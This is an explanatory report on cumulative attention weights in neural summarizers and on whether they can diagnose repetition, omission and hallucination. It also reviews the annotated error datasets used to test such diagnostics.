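# Cumulative Attention as a Diagnostic for Errors in Neural Summarization, and the Limits of Attention as Explanation

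## How does a neural model write a summary, and what goes wrong in it?

Automatic summarization produces a short text that keeps the main information of a longer one, the source. Most older systems were extractive, meaning that they selected whole sentences from the source and joined them together. Abstractive systems write their own sentences and may use words that aren't in the source. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) notes that extraction is easier, because long copied passages are already grammatical and mostly accurate. Paraphrase and generalization need the abstractive approach. Neural networks made that approach workable in the mid-2010s, and large language models now summarize on request.

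Because an abstractive summarizer words its summary freely, it may repeat itself, leave out the main point or state something that the source does not support. Each time it writes a word, it computes attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each position in the source. Some researchers add up the weights that each source word receives over the whole summary and treat the total, called the word's cumulative attention, as a record of what the model used and ignored. If they are right, the totals could help explain a bad summary, but researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

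### One token at a time

A neural summarizer handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The early models of See and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 whole words, and their simplest one printed a placeholder for unknown words instead of the name of Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari. Most later models can assemble almost any name from pieces of words.

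The classic design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position. The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the summary so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a likely token and appends it to the summary. Every token becomes input to the later steps, so an early mistake stays in the text that the decoder has to continue.

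### The attention computation

Attention carries information from one position to another. Its standard form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Every position that can supply information has a key vector and a value vector, and the position that receives information has a query vector. The model computes all three by multiplying a position's current vector by matrices learned in training.

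The computation starts with a score for each supplying position: the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. That yields the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. For many queries at once, the formula is

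Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. The division keeps the scores from growing with dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

Suppose the source has three tokens, "council", "closes" and "library", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the proportions in which the value vectors are mixed, so the decoder receives 67% of the vector for "council", 24% of the one for "closes" and 9% of the one for "library". A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, because a large share of a vector close to zero adds very little.

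An attention head is one such computation, with its own matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their results and passes them through a small network, and a model stacks many layers. The original Transformer had six decoder layers with eight heads each, which makes 48 separate sets of weights over the source for every token it wrote. A single value for the attention on a source word therefore requires choosing some of these heads or averaging over them. The encoder's layers add another complication because they mix information across positions. The vector the decoder uses at "library" also holds information from the words around it.

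### Where the source sits in different models

The model that See and colleagues built, the pointer-generator, predates the Transformer's use in summarization. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes tokens in order and updates a running state, and it computes a single set of attention weights per decoding step. It also uses those weights to copy. The probability of writing a word *w* is

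P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (sum of the attention weights on *w* in the source)

where P_vocab is the probability from the ordinary vocabulary and p_gen, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between composing and copying. When the finished model wrote summaries, p_gen averaged only 0.17. Most of the probability thus came straight from the attention weights, a direct link to the output that ordinary Transformers lack.

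Research on summarization often uses three encoder-decoder Transformer models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, which differ mainly in their pretraining. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains the model to restore corrupted texts. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removes important sentences from documents and trains the model to write the missing ones, a task close to summarization. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) presents T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another. In all three models, the decoder draws on the encoded source through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. Separate self-attention heads connect source tokens with one another, and summary tokens with earlier summary tokens.

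Most of today's large language models have no encoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT, Llama and Qwen among the families that keep only the decoder and drop cross-attention. These models apply self-attention to a single sequence containing the instruction, the source and the summary so far. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift to the success of the GPT models rather than to any proven weakness of the encoder-decoder design.

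The model's architecture affects how attention to the source can be measured. In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention weights cover only the source and add up to 1 at every decoding step. In a decoder-only model, the weights still add up to 1 but also cover the instruction and the summary so far, so the source's share can rise and fall.

### Two news datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of news articles with human-written summaries, called references. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two publishers added. XSum pairs BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 with their single-sentence introductions, usually written by the article's author. The figures below come from See and colleagues and from *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), which introduced XSum.

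| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Article–summary pairs | about 312,000 | 226,711 |
| Average article | 781 tokens | 431 words |
| Average reference | 56 tokens, 3 to 4 sentences | 23 words, 1 sentence |
| Reference words absent from the article | about 17% | 36% |
| Reference word pairs absent from the article | about 54% | 83% |

A model can do well on CNN/DailyMail by staying close to the source. See and colleagues found that the first three sentences of the article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, while their best model scored 39.5. That model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time. On XSum, the article's opening sentence scores only 16.3, so a system has to rephrase.

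Many reference summaries in XSum contain details that their articles do not support, which affects any study of unsupported content. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators check each of the summaries of 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the human-written references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. This happens because XSum removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the summary, and that sentence often contains a first name, date or place that the rest of the article does not repeat. Training rewards a model for matching the reference word by word, so a model trained on XSum is rewarded for adding details that are not in the article.

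### Four kinds of error

Take this invented article as the source:

> The town council of Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library. Mayor Tom Bell supported the plan and councillor Anna Reyes opposed it. The closure will save the town £200,000 a year. A clinic will move into the building in spring.

Repetition means needlessly restating the same content, as in "Harwick's council voted to close the library and voted to close the library." In a real case, the pointer-generator summarized a tennis report with two consecutive sentences that both ended with Andy Murray "getting a scare from 21 year-old austrian dominic thiem".

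An omission leaves out a key point of the source. The article supports everything in the summary "Harwick's council held a vote on Tuesday, and Anna Reyes opposed the plan," but the summary doesn't mention that the library will close. Every summary drops most of its source, so identifying omissions requires deciding which points are key. One common shortcut is to use the points in a reference summary. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts a factual entity as omitted when it appears in the reference but not in the model's summary. This is convenient but somewhat unfair because, as See and colleagues point out, a news article of 39 sentences, the average in their data, offers many equally good choices of three or four highlights.

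Unsupported content is called hallucination, and Maynez and colleagues classify it by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination distorts or wrongly recombines material from the source, as in "Mayor Tom Bell opposed the closure of the Mill Lane library." Bell, the library and the opposition are all in the article, so a check that only looks for names missing from it would not catch the error. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither states nor implies, as in "Harwick's council voted to close its 90-year-old library."

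The two are not always easy to tell apart. See and colleagues' simplest model turned a promise to "thwart criminals" into one to "destabilize nigeria's economy". The source mentions Nigeria's instability, so an annotator could defend either label.

How often such errors occur depends heavily on the models and texts studied. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) converted several collections of human-annotated errors into one format. Unsupported words made up 3% of the summaries in one collection and 46.6% in another, which consists of older systems' output on XSum.

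### Supported is not the same as true

If the Harwick library really is 90 years old, the last invented sentence would be true even though its source doesn't support it. A summary can also be false but supported by its source, as it would be if the article's savings figure was wrong and the summary repeated it.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, measured how often summaries add information that is true but not supported by the source. In one example, BART expanded a source's "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct, but the article doesn't give his title or first name. They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The source supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9%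 were intrinsic errors. About half of the extrinsic additions were true.

Maynez and colleagues had found a much higher error rate, with over 90% of hallucinations wrong even for their best system. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maynez and colleagues tested older models. They also judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a sentence count as wrong, and they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed.

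The distinction also affects comparisons between people and machines. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters ranked the reference above a given model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases. They preferred the references for informativeness and agreement with the source, but found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against the source is harsher on people, because people's additions are more often facts included deliberately for context, while models' additions are more often made up. On their science-news dataset, the references scored below the models' average when checked only against the source, but recovered when the checkers consulted outside knowledge.

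### Detecting an error and explaining it

Many papers call a supported summary "faithful", but the word also describes explanations that match what went on inside a model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many researchers confuse the two meanings. This report uses "supported" for summaries and "faithful" only for explanations.

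Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a summarizer writes that Mayor Bell opposed the closure, and a heat map of its attention weights highlights the words "Anna Reyes opposed it". A plausible explanation is that the model took the verb from the wrong politician, but this is faithful only if the output depended on those words. One test is to delete them from the article and run the model again. If it still writes that Bell opposed the closure, that is evidence against the explanation, though Jacovi and Goldberg caution that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the rest.

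Asking people whether the heat map looks right would not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of text, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because every explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

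Detecting an error is different from explaining it. A detector for the Bell sentence only has to mark "opposed" as unsupported, which it can do without access to the model that wrote the sentence. One detector in Huang and Lane's comparison was another language model, GPT-5-mini, prompted to find the unsupported words. Its results were the most consistent across six kinds of task, though far from perfect, and they gave no clue to why the original model had gone wrong. A faithful explanation shows what an output depended on, but not whether the output is right.

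A signal can be good at detecting errors but worthless as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

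## What is cumulative attention, and how is it computed?

If a(t, i) is the cross-attention weight on source token i at decoding step t, the token's cumulative attention is the sum of its weights over all T steps:

c(i) = a(1, i) + a(2, i) + … + a(T, i)

Ma, Lan and colleagues (2020) define it this way for BART and PEGASUS in *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization*. See and colleagues had already kept such a running total, called a coverage vector, and fed it back into the attention computation to discourage repetition.

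Since the weights at each step add up to 1, the totals for all the source tokens add up to T. A 60-token summary therefore has 60 units of attention in total, regardless of its quality. Dividing each total by T gives the step-averaged attention, c(i)/T, which adds up to 1 over the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to look for translations that are largely unrelated to their source.

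The decoder has to distribute a full unit of attention weight over the source at every step, even when the next word hardly depends on the source, for instance because grammar or a stock phrase leaves little choice. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) puts 17.6% of the decisions on XSum in this category. The totals therefore include attention that may have had little effect on the summary.

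### What the sum leaves out

In this example, the source has three words, "council", "closes" and "library", and the summary has three tokens. The table gives the weights on the source words, in that order, for three imaginary decoders.

| Decoder | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Cumulative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the source | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (1, 1, 1) |
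| Spreads its attention evenly | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Stays on the first word | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (2.4, 0.3, 0.3) |

The scanning decoder concentrates on one word at a time and the even one spreads its attention across all the words, but their totals are identical. A decoder that scanned from right to left would also produce the same totals. The sum discards both the order in which the decoder attends to the words and how focused it is at each step. Totals of (2.4, 0.3, 0.3) are also ambiguous, because weights of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are just one of several sequences that add up to them.

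An analyst who wants this information has to measure it before summing the attention weights. One measure of focus is the share of the weight that would have to move to make the distribution even. That share is 47% at every step for the scanning decoder and for the one that stays on the first word, and 0% for the one that spreads its weight evenly. Comparing consecutive steps captures order. The scanning decoder moves 70% of its weight from each step to the next, while the other two move none.

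Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, compared attention at consecutive steps of German-to-English translation, using a distance that reflects both how much weight moves and how far along the sentence it moves. On average, the model shifted its attention less when it hallucinated. The distance averaged 0.124 in 2,882 correct translations and 0.082 in 324 hallucinated ones, which were repetitive or largely unrelated to the source.

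Discarding information can also help. Suppose a model scans the source when it translates correctly and stays on one word when it hallucinates. Focus measured step by step is 0.47 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If the analyst averages attention over the steps before measuring focus, scanning scores 0 and staying on one word scores 0.47.

Results on a shared set of annotated translations fit this pattern. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random non-error, where 0.5 is guessing. For translations completely detached from the source, Guerreiro and colleagues averaged attention across steps before measuring it and reached 0.96 in the last decoder layer. Onyshchuk and colleagues measured each step before averaging and reached 0.75 in the same layer. The two teams also used different distance measures, so the order may not explain the whole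 gap.

### Choosing layers and heads

The formula for c(i) uses one attention weight per source token and step, but the large version of BART produces 192, one for each of the 16 heads in its 12 decoder layers. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, add up the weights from all heads and layers, while Ma and colleagues average them. These two methods rank the source tokens identically and differ only in scale. Guerreiro and colleagues average the weights from only the last layer's heads, which can change the ranking.

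Taking the maximum over heads instead of the average can also change which words rank highest. Suppose one of BART's 192 heads gives "library" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01, while every head gives "council" 0.02. The averages are about 0.015 for "library" and 0.02 for "council", so "council" ranks higher. The maximums are 0.9 and 0.02, so "library" ranks higher. A maximum preserves a high weight from a specialized head, but it also preserves one from an irrelevant head, and the resulting totals no longer add up to the number of steps.

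Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, defend averaging over all layers and heads as a way to remove noise. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, instead give each head's score to a classifier, which learns how to weight each head. They trained it on question answering by Llama-2, a decoder-only model with 1,024 heads, and tested it on XSum summaries. Its AUROC was 0.582 with all the heads and 0.670 with 48% of them. For Llama-3.1, selecting heads made almost no difference (0.687 against 0.689). The reported selection rules were the ones with the best test results, so they probably look better than they are.

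The choice of layer can matter even more. In the six-layer translation model that Onyshchuk and colleagues studied, the AUROC for wholly detached translations was 0.584 in the first layer, 0.946 in the third and 0.750 in the last. For repetitive translations, the last layer's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing because the measure tended to rank correct translations as more suspicious than repetitive ones.

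### From tokens to words and sentences

Readers think in words and sentences, so an analyst usually has to combine the scores of individual tokens. If a model splits "Reyes" into "Rey" and "es", with totals of 0.2 and 0.1, the word's score is 0.3 as a sum, 0.15 as an average and 0.2 as a maximum. Summing keeps the overall total at T, but it favours long words and sentences. If attention is spread evenly, a 40-token sentence receives four times as much as a 10-token one. Averaging removes that advantage, but it can make a long sentence with one crucial name look unimportant.

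*Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems* (Manakul and Gales, 2021) sums the attention weights within each sentence. BART spreads its attention widely on CNN/DailyMail, where articles average 29 sentences. At a typical step, the five sentences with the most weight held about half the total, and it took 25 sentences to reach 90%.

They then let the decoder attend to only the top five sentences at each step, chosen anew each time. ROUGE-1 fell only from 44.03 to 43.94, whereas using five random sentences lowered it to 39.06. So removing about half of the attention had almost no effect on the summary's word overlap with the reference. These small weights still add up across steps, so a sentence can build up a sizable total without contributing much.

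Researchers looking for individual errors also have to divide up the summary, because totals over a whole summary can't show which sentence is wrong. Matys and colleagues average their scores over sliding windows of eight tokens. Yan and colleagues give each summary token one vote, which goes to the source sentence with the most summed attention weight, and link a summary sentence to the source sentences that get enough of its votes. Voting stops a single token with very concentrated attention from dominating the result, but it treats narrow and overwhelming wins the same.

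### Correcting for length

Raw attention totals grow with the length of the summary, so a repetitive summary often has higher totals just because it is longer. Averaging over decoding steps corrects for summary length, but a longer source still divides the same attention among more tokens. Multiplying each average by the number of source tokens corrects for source length too. A score of 1 then means that a token received an even share of the attention.

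A rule from machine translation shows what can go wrong without a correction. As Guerreiro and colleagues describe it, a high proportion of source words with total attention below 0.2 is a warning sign. A translation is about as long as its source, so a source word's total attention averages close to 1, and 0.2 is low by comparison.

Summaries are much shorter than their sources. Manakul and Gales report that CNN/DailyMail articles average 870 tokens and their summaries 67. With 67 units of attention, at most 335 source tokens can reach 0.2, so at least 61% of the article must fall below it, however good the summary is. See and colleagues note that a summary, unlike a translation, doesn't need to cover its source evenly.

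Even corrected scores may not be comparable between texts of very different lengths, since attention can be more uneven over a long source. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore compare a translation's attention only with that of good translations whose length is within 10% of its own.

### Removing attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, often a start symbol or a punctuation mark, that collects a lot of attention whatever the model is writing. In an example from *Source-side Prediction for Neural Headline Generation* (2017), a model turns "tokyo stocks closed higher" into "tokyo stocks end higher" and gives its largest attention weight to the source sentence's full stop while writing "tokyo" and "end". Manakul and Gales point out that full stops can have small value vectors, so a large weight on one may have little effect on the output.

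To remove such tokens, Xu and colleagues count the steps at which each source token receives more than a threshold weight, and discard the 5% of tokens with the highest counts. The rule needs no list of punctuation marks, but it may also discard a word that is central to the whole summary. It is particularly risky in a study of repetition, because a model that keeps attending to one phrase would give that phrase a high count, and the rule would then discard the evidence of repetition.

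The analyst must also decide whether to rescale what remains. Suppose the totals over three steps are 0.6 for "council", 0.3 for "closes", 0.3 for "library" and 1.8 for the full stop. Without the full stop, the remaining attention is 1.2, which rescales to shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. Those shares describe the content words fairly but hide that 60% of the attention went to punctuation. Guerreiro and colleagues note that hallucinations in translation often come with attention concentrated on punctuation and the end-of-sequence token, so removing the sinks could also remove a pattern useful for detecting them.

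### Matching the weights to the finished summary

Summarizers often use beam search, which develops several partial summaries, called beams, at once. At each step, the system extends every beam with possible next tokens and keeps the few most probable results (Manakul and Gales kept four). Each beam has its own attention weights because the decoder's queries depend on the text written so far, so Ma and colleagues keep a separate running sum for each beam.

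The analyst needs the sum for the final summary. That summary may have been in slot 3 at one step and slot 1 at the next. If the software stores weights by slot, reading slot 1 throughout mixes in weights from discarded drafts. A safer method is to feed the finished summary through the decoder again and record the weights at each step.

The same method works for text the model did not generate. Ma and colleagues feed human-written reference summaries through the decoder to learn how attention should be distributed for a good summary, then steer beam search towards that distribution. Totals from a reference can't explain an error in the model's own summary, though, because the decoder was processing different text.

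The weights may also be misaligned with the tokens by one step. The decoder computes the weights of step t before the system chooses token t, so they would be the same whichever token it chose. Matys and colleagues therefore propose describing a token by the weights of the following step, when the token has become part of the input. This shift hardly changes a total over a long summary, but it can change the explanation of a single word.

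Neither alignment is exact. Xu and colleagues found that when BART and PEGASUS are confident about the next token, much of their attention goes to places in the source where that token or the one just written appears. They suggest that the model uses the last word it wrote to find its place in the source, then copies the next one.

### Models without an encoder

Because a decoder-only model also attends to the instruction and the summary so far, the totals of the source tokens add up to less than T, and the source's share tends to shrink as the summary grows. Suppose the instruction has 50 tokens and the source has 800. If attention is spread evenly over all tokens, the source receives 94% of the weight at the first step but only 80% once the summary has 150 tokens, simply because there are more tokens to attend to.

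Matys and colleagues give their classifier the source's share of the total input length at each step so that it can account for this decline. Rescaling the source weights to add up to 1 is simpler, but it removes important information about how much attention the source received in total. Weights of (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) both become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), although the source received 40% of the attention in the first case and 4% in the second. When Matys and colleagues need weights that add up to 1, they leave the source weights unchanged and add one entry for the attention on everything else.

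The changing share of attention on the source might also show when a decoder-only model generates text without drawing on the source at all, which cross-attention weights can't show. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical documents, scores how much each generated token attends to the source and combines the scores for each stretch of the summary. It also prompts a language model to check separately whether the source supports the text, rather than treating a high score as proof.

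Matys and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, does not provide the attention weights. Some models use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to the most recent part of the text, so part of a long source may receive no weight.

### Three hypotheses about errors

If cumulative attention shows what the model used, too much attention should go with repetition, too little with omission, and misplaced attention with unsupported content. Researchers testing these hypotheses need to choose their method before they look at the errors. Six choices with three options each give 729 ways to compute cumulative attention, and some of them will probably fit a few hundred annotated summaries by chance.

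Tests of cumulative attention also need enough errors of the right kind. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. BART's summaries contained 115 omissions but only two needless repetitions and two intrinsic errors. An older recurrent model without a copying mechanism produced 139 repetitions and 304 intrinsic errors. BART's summaries would therefore contain too few repetitions for a useful test of whether attention predicts them.

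**Repetition.** The hypothesis predicts that, in summaries of similar length, source words behind a repeated statement have higher totals than words behind a statement made once. But repetition itself could raise the totals. If a decoder attends to "closes" whenever it writes about the closure, writing about it twice doubles the total. High attention could then help detect the repetition but would not explain it. If attention is the cause, it should return to the same source words before the repeated phrase begins, and preventing that return should prevent the repetition. Cumulative attention alone can't test the timing, because the sum doesn't record when the decoder attended to each word.

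**Omission.** Low attention is normal for most of an article, so a useful test compares the key points that a summary includes with those it omits. In the Harwick example, the bad summary mentioned the council's vote but not the closure of the library. The hypothesis predicts that "close" and "library" received less attention than when the model reports the closure. This difference also has to hold among sentences of similar length and position, because news summarizers favour the start of an article. If omitted key points receive as much attention as included ones, the hypothesis is wrong and the model must lose them at some other stage.

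**Unsupported content.** Researchers disagree about what "misplaced" attention looks like here. Yan and colleagues treat diffuse attention as a sign that a statement lacks support, while Guerreiro and colleagues treat attention concentrated on very few tokens as a sign of hallucination. Onyshchuk and colleagues describe low concentration as the warning sign, but in their measurements attention was more concentrated for hallucinated translations (0.296) than for correct ones (0.249). These studies cover different tasks and models, so both patterns may exist. Researchers have to specify which pattern they expect before testing, because a hypothesis that counts either one as confirmation can't be falsified.

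The prediction also depends on the error. When a summary calls the Harwick library "90-year-old", no words in the article support the claim, so the weights might be diffuse or might fall on a sink. When it says that Mayor Bell opposed the closure, we might expect that the decoder attended to the words about Anna Reyes while writing "opposed", but it would have to attend to the same words to write correctly that Reyes opposed the plan. A fair test would compare the weights for the false sentence with those for a true one about the same people. It would also have to use the weights for "opposed" alone, because a single step supplies only one-sixtieth of the total attention in a 60-token summary.

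## How is an error diagnostic checked against human annotations?

To test whether attention predicts errors, researchers need summaries in which people have marked the errors. Several teams have published such collections, mostly to compare summarizers or automatic checkers. The collections differ in what counts as an error, who marked the errors, and whether a label applies to a word, a sentence or a whole summary. These differences determine which hypotheses about attention each collection can be used to test.

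### PolyTope

Huang and colleagues compared their ten systems using PolyTope, an annotation scheme that covers repetition, omission and unsupported content together. They adapted it from the Multidimensional Quality Metric, a framework for assessing writing. An annotator reads the article beside a summary, selects the faulty words and assigns one of eight issue types:

- addition: unnecessary or irrelevant material from the source
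- omission: a missing key point
- intrinsic inaccuracy: a misrepresentation of something in the source
- extrinsic inaccuracy: content that is absent from the source and factually wrong
- positive-negative aspect: a reversed statement, such as "don't push a button" for "push a button"
- duplication: needless repetition of a word or longer passage
- word order: misplaced parts of a sentence
- word form: errors of agreement, tense and the like

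The extrinsic category is narrower than the one Maynez and colleagues use, because a true addition doesn't count.

The annotator also records which part of the sentence is wrong, such as the subject, a number or the whole sentence. Software then looks up the severity in a fixed table. An omitted subject is critical, for example, and a duplicated one is major. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words in the summary)

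and the published scores correspond to penalties of 5 for a critical error, 2.5 for a major one and 0.5 for a minor one.

In one example, police charged two French tourists with animal cruelty for allegedly lighting an aerosol spray next to a quokka, a small Australian marsupial. A 72-word summary blamed the detectives instead. Its error log lists three critical errors (the word "detectives", the missing criminal charges and a sentence that lacks its subject, the quokka) and one major duplication. The penalties total 17.5, so the summary scores 75.69.

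A second summary of the same article shows how easily people miss errors. It gives the date of the court hearing as 3 April, but the article says 17 April. The published log doesn't list this mistake. Counting it would have lowered the score from 89.29 to 82.14.

Three annotators with a background in linguistics annotated the summaries after a qualifying test and two pilot studies. Each covered all ten summaries for 50 of the 150 articles, without knowing which system had written which, and they then cross-checked the results. On 20 documents, the correlation between annotators was 0.86. This is high, but it shows only that their results rose and fell together, and two annotators can give a summary the same score while marking different words.

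The table gives the main error counts for seven of the systems.

| System | Additions | Omissions | Duplications | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 329 | 196 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| BertSumExt (extractive) | 160 | 185 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Recurrent network without copying | 125 | 329 | 139 | 304 | 42 | 160 |
| Pointer-generator | 117 | 286 | 68 | 14 | 0 | 70 |
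| Bottom-Up (selects words, then writes) | 207 | 287 | 6 | 68 | 4 | 84 |
| BertSumExtAbs (pretrained encoder) | 165 | 213 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 48 |
| BART | 135 | 115 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 30 |

Omissions are common in every system, so PolyTope is promising for studying them. It is nearly useless for studying extrinsic errors, because the ten systems made only 46 and one obsolete model made 42 of those.

PolyTope provides labels that could be used to test attention, but Huang and colleagues did not measure attention. They plot which source sentences each system used and write that BART "can attend to sentences all around the whole document", but they made the plot by comparing the finished summaries with the source sentences using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. They also suggest, from error counts and sample outputs rather than attention weights, that a mechanism for preventing repetition disturbs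 the pointer-generator's attention and so causes other errors.

### Labels for sentences and words

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) concentrates on unsupported content. Its dataset, FRANK, contains 2,250 summaries, produced by five systems for 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and by four systems for 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers judged each sentence and classified any errors using seven categories, which include a wrong relation, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, a wrong link between statements, and content that is not in the article. Workers had to score over 85% on a qualifying test, and the team kept checking them with artificial errors. FRANK has no labels for omission or repetition.

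Sentence labels are too coarse for many questions about attention, because the decoder's attention weights differ at every word. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) converted FRANK's labels for 250 BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles into word labels. They reran BART to get the attention weights, but the public version produced slightly different summaries, so they corrected the labels by hand. The final data had 57 hallucinated words out of 15,700, or 0.4%.

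To get more errors, they built a second collection, TLHD-CNNDM, from 150 sentences written by BART. They ranked BART's sentences by how many separate pieces of the article each one combined, and then by how many of its words were missing from the article, both relative to length. They took the top 75 from each list. Three volunteers annotated each sentence. Of the 2,100 words, 299 were hallucinated, with 248 extrinsic and 51 intrinsic.

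This selection raised the error rate from 0.4% to 14.2%, but the selected sentences are unusual. Both rankings are based on word overlap with the source, so a detector that also uses word overlap may perform quite differently on them than on ordinary output.

The annotators had to mark as few words as possible. In the example from their instructions, the article says that the footballer Sergio Aguero was on the bench, but the summary says it was Yaya Toure. The correct annotation is only the name "Yaya Toure". Someone could reasonably mark "left on the bench" instead, since that is what the summary wrongly says about Toure. The choice matters a lot for a study of attention because the two annotations correspond to different decoding steps and therefore to different weights.

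### Merged collections

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) merged nine collections of annotated summaries, including PolyTope and FRANK, into AggreFact. It reduced the annotations to one label per summary, consistent or inconsistent with the source, and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that generated them. In the CNN/DailyMail data, 73% of the summaries came from systems older than the first Transformer summarizers. Automatic checkers did about ten points worse there on summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5 than on those by the oldest systems. An average over the whole collection therefore mostly reflects errors that newer systems seldom make.

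AggreFact counts PolyTope's additions, omissions and duplications as consistent with the source. This is reasonable for a study of unsupported content, but it makes the labels unsuitable for testing the other two hypotheses. If a detector correctly flagged a repetitive summary, the flag would count as a false alarm.

SHAM-Bench, the 2026 collection by Huang and Lane, keeps the exact position of each error. Of its 6,461 texts from six kinds of task, 3,640 are summaries. Large language models wrote 1,645 of these, which come from the RAGTruth and FaithBench collections. The other 1,995 are the older systems' XSum summaries, so a result for "summarization" in SHAM-Bench is largely a result about models from before 2020. Conversion to a common format also reduced FaithBench's separate categories of questionable, benign and unwanted hallucinations to a yes-or-no label for each word.

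### How well annotators agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark a random 10% of sentences as wrong. They will agree on 82% of sentences by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators actually agree on 91% of sentences, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

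For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues report a κ of 0.58 on whether a sentence has an error, and 0.39 on the type of error when all three workers agreed there was one. The workers' majority verdict matched an expert's much more closely (0.86), but this check covered only 20 summaries. For *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) hired two annotators experienced in labelling such errors to mark unsupported words in 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS. The annotators discussed their disagreements after every 50 articles, each with two summaries, yet κ was only 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail.

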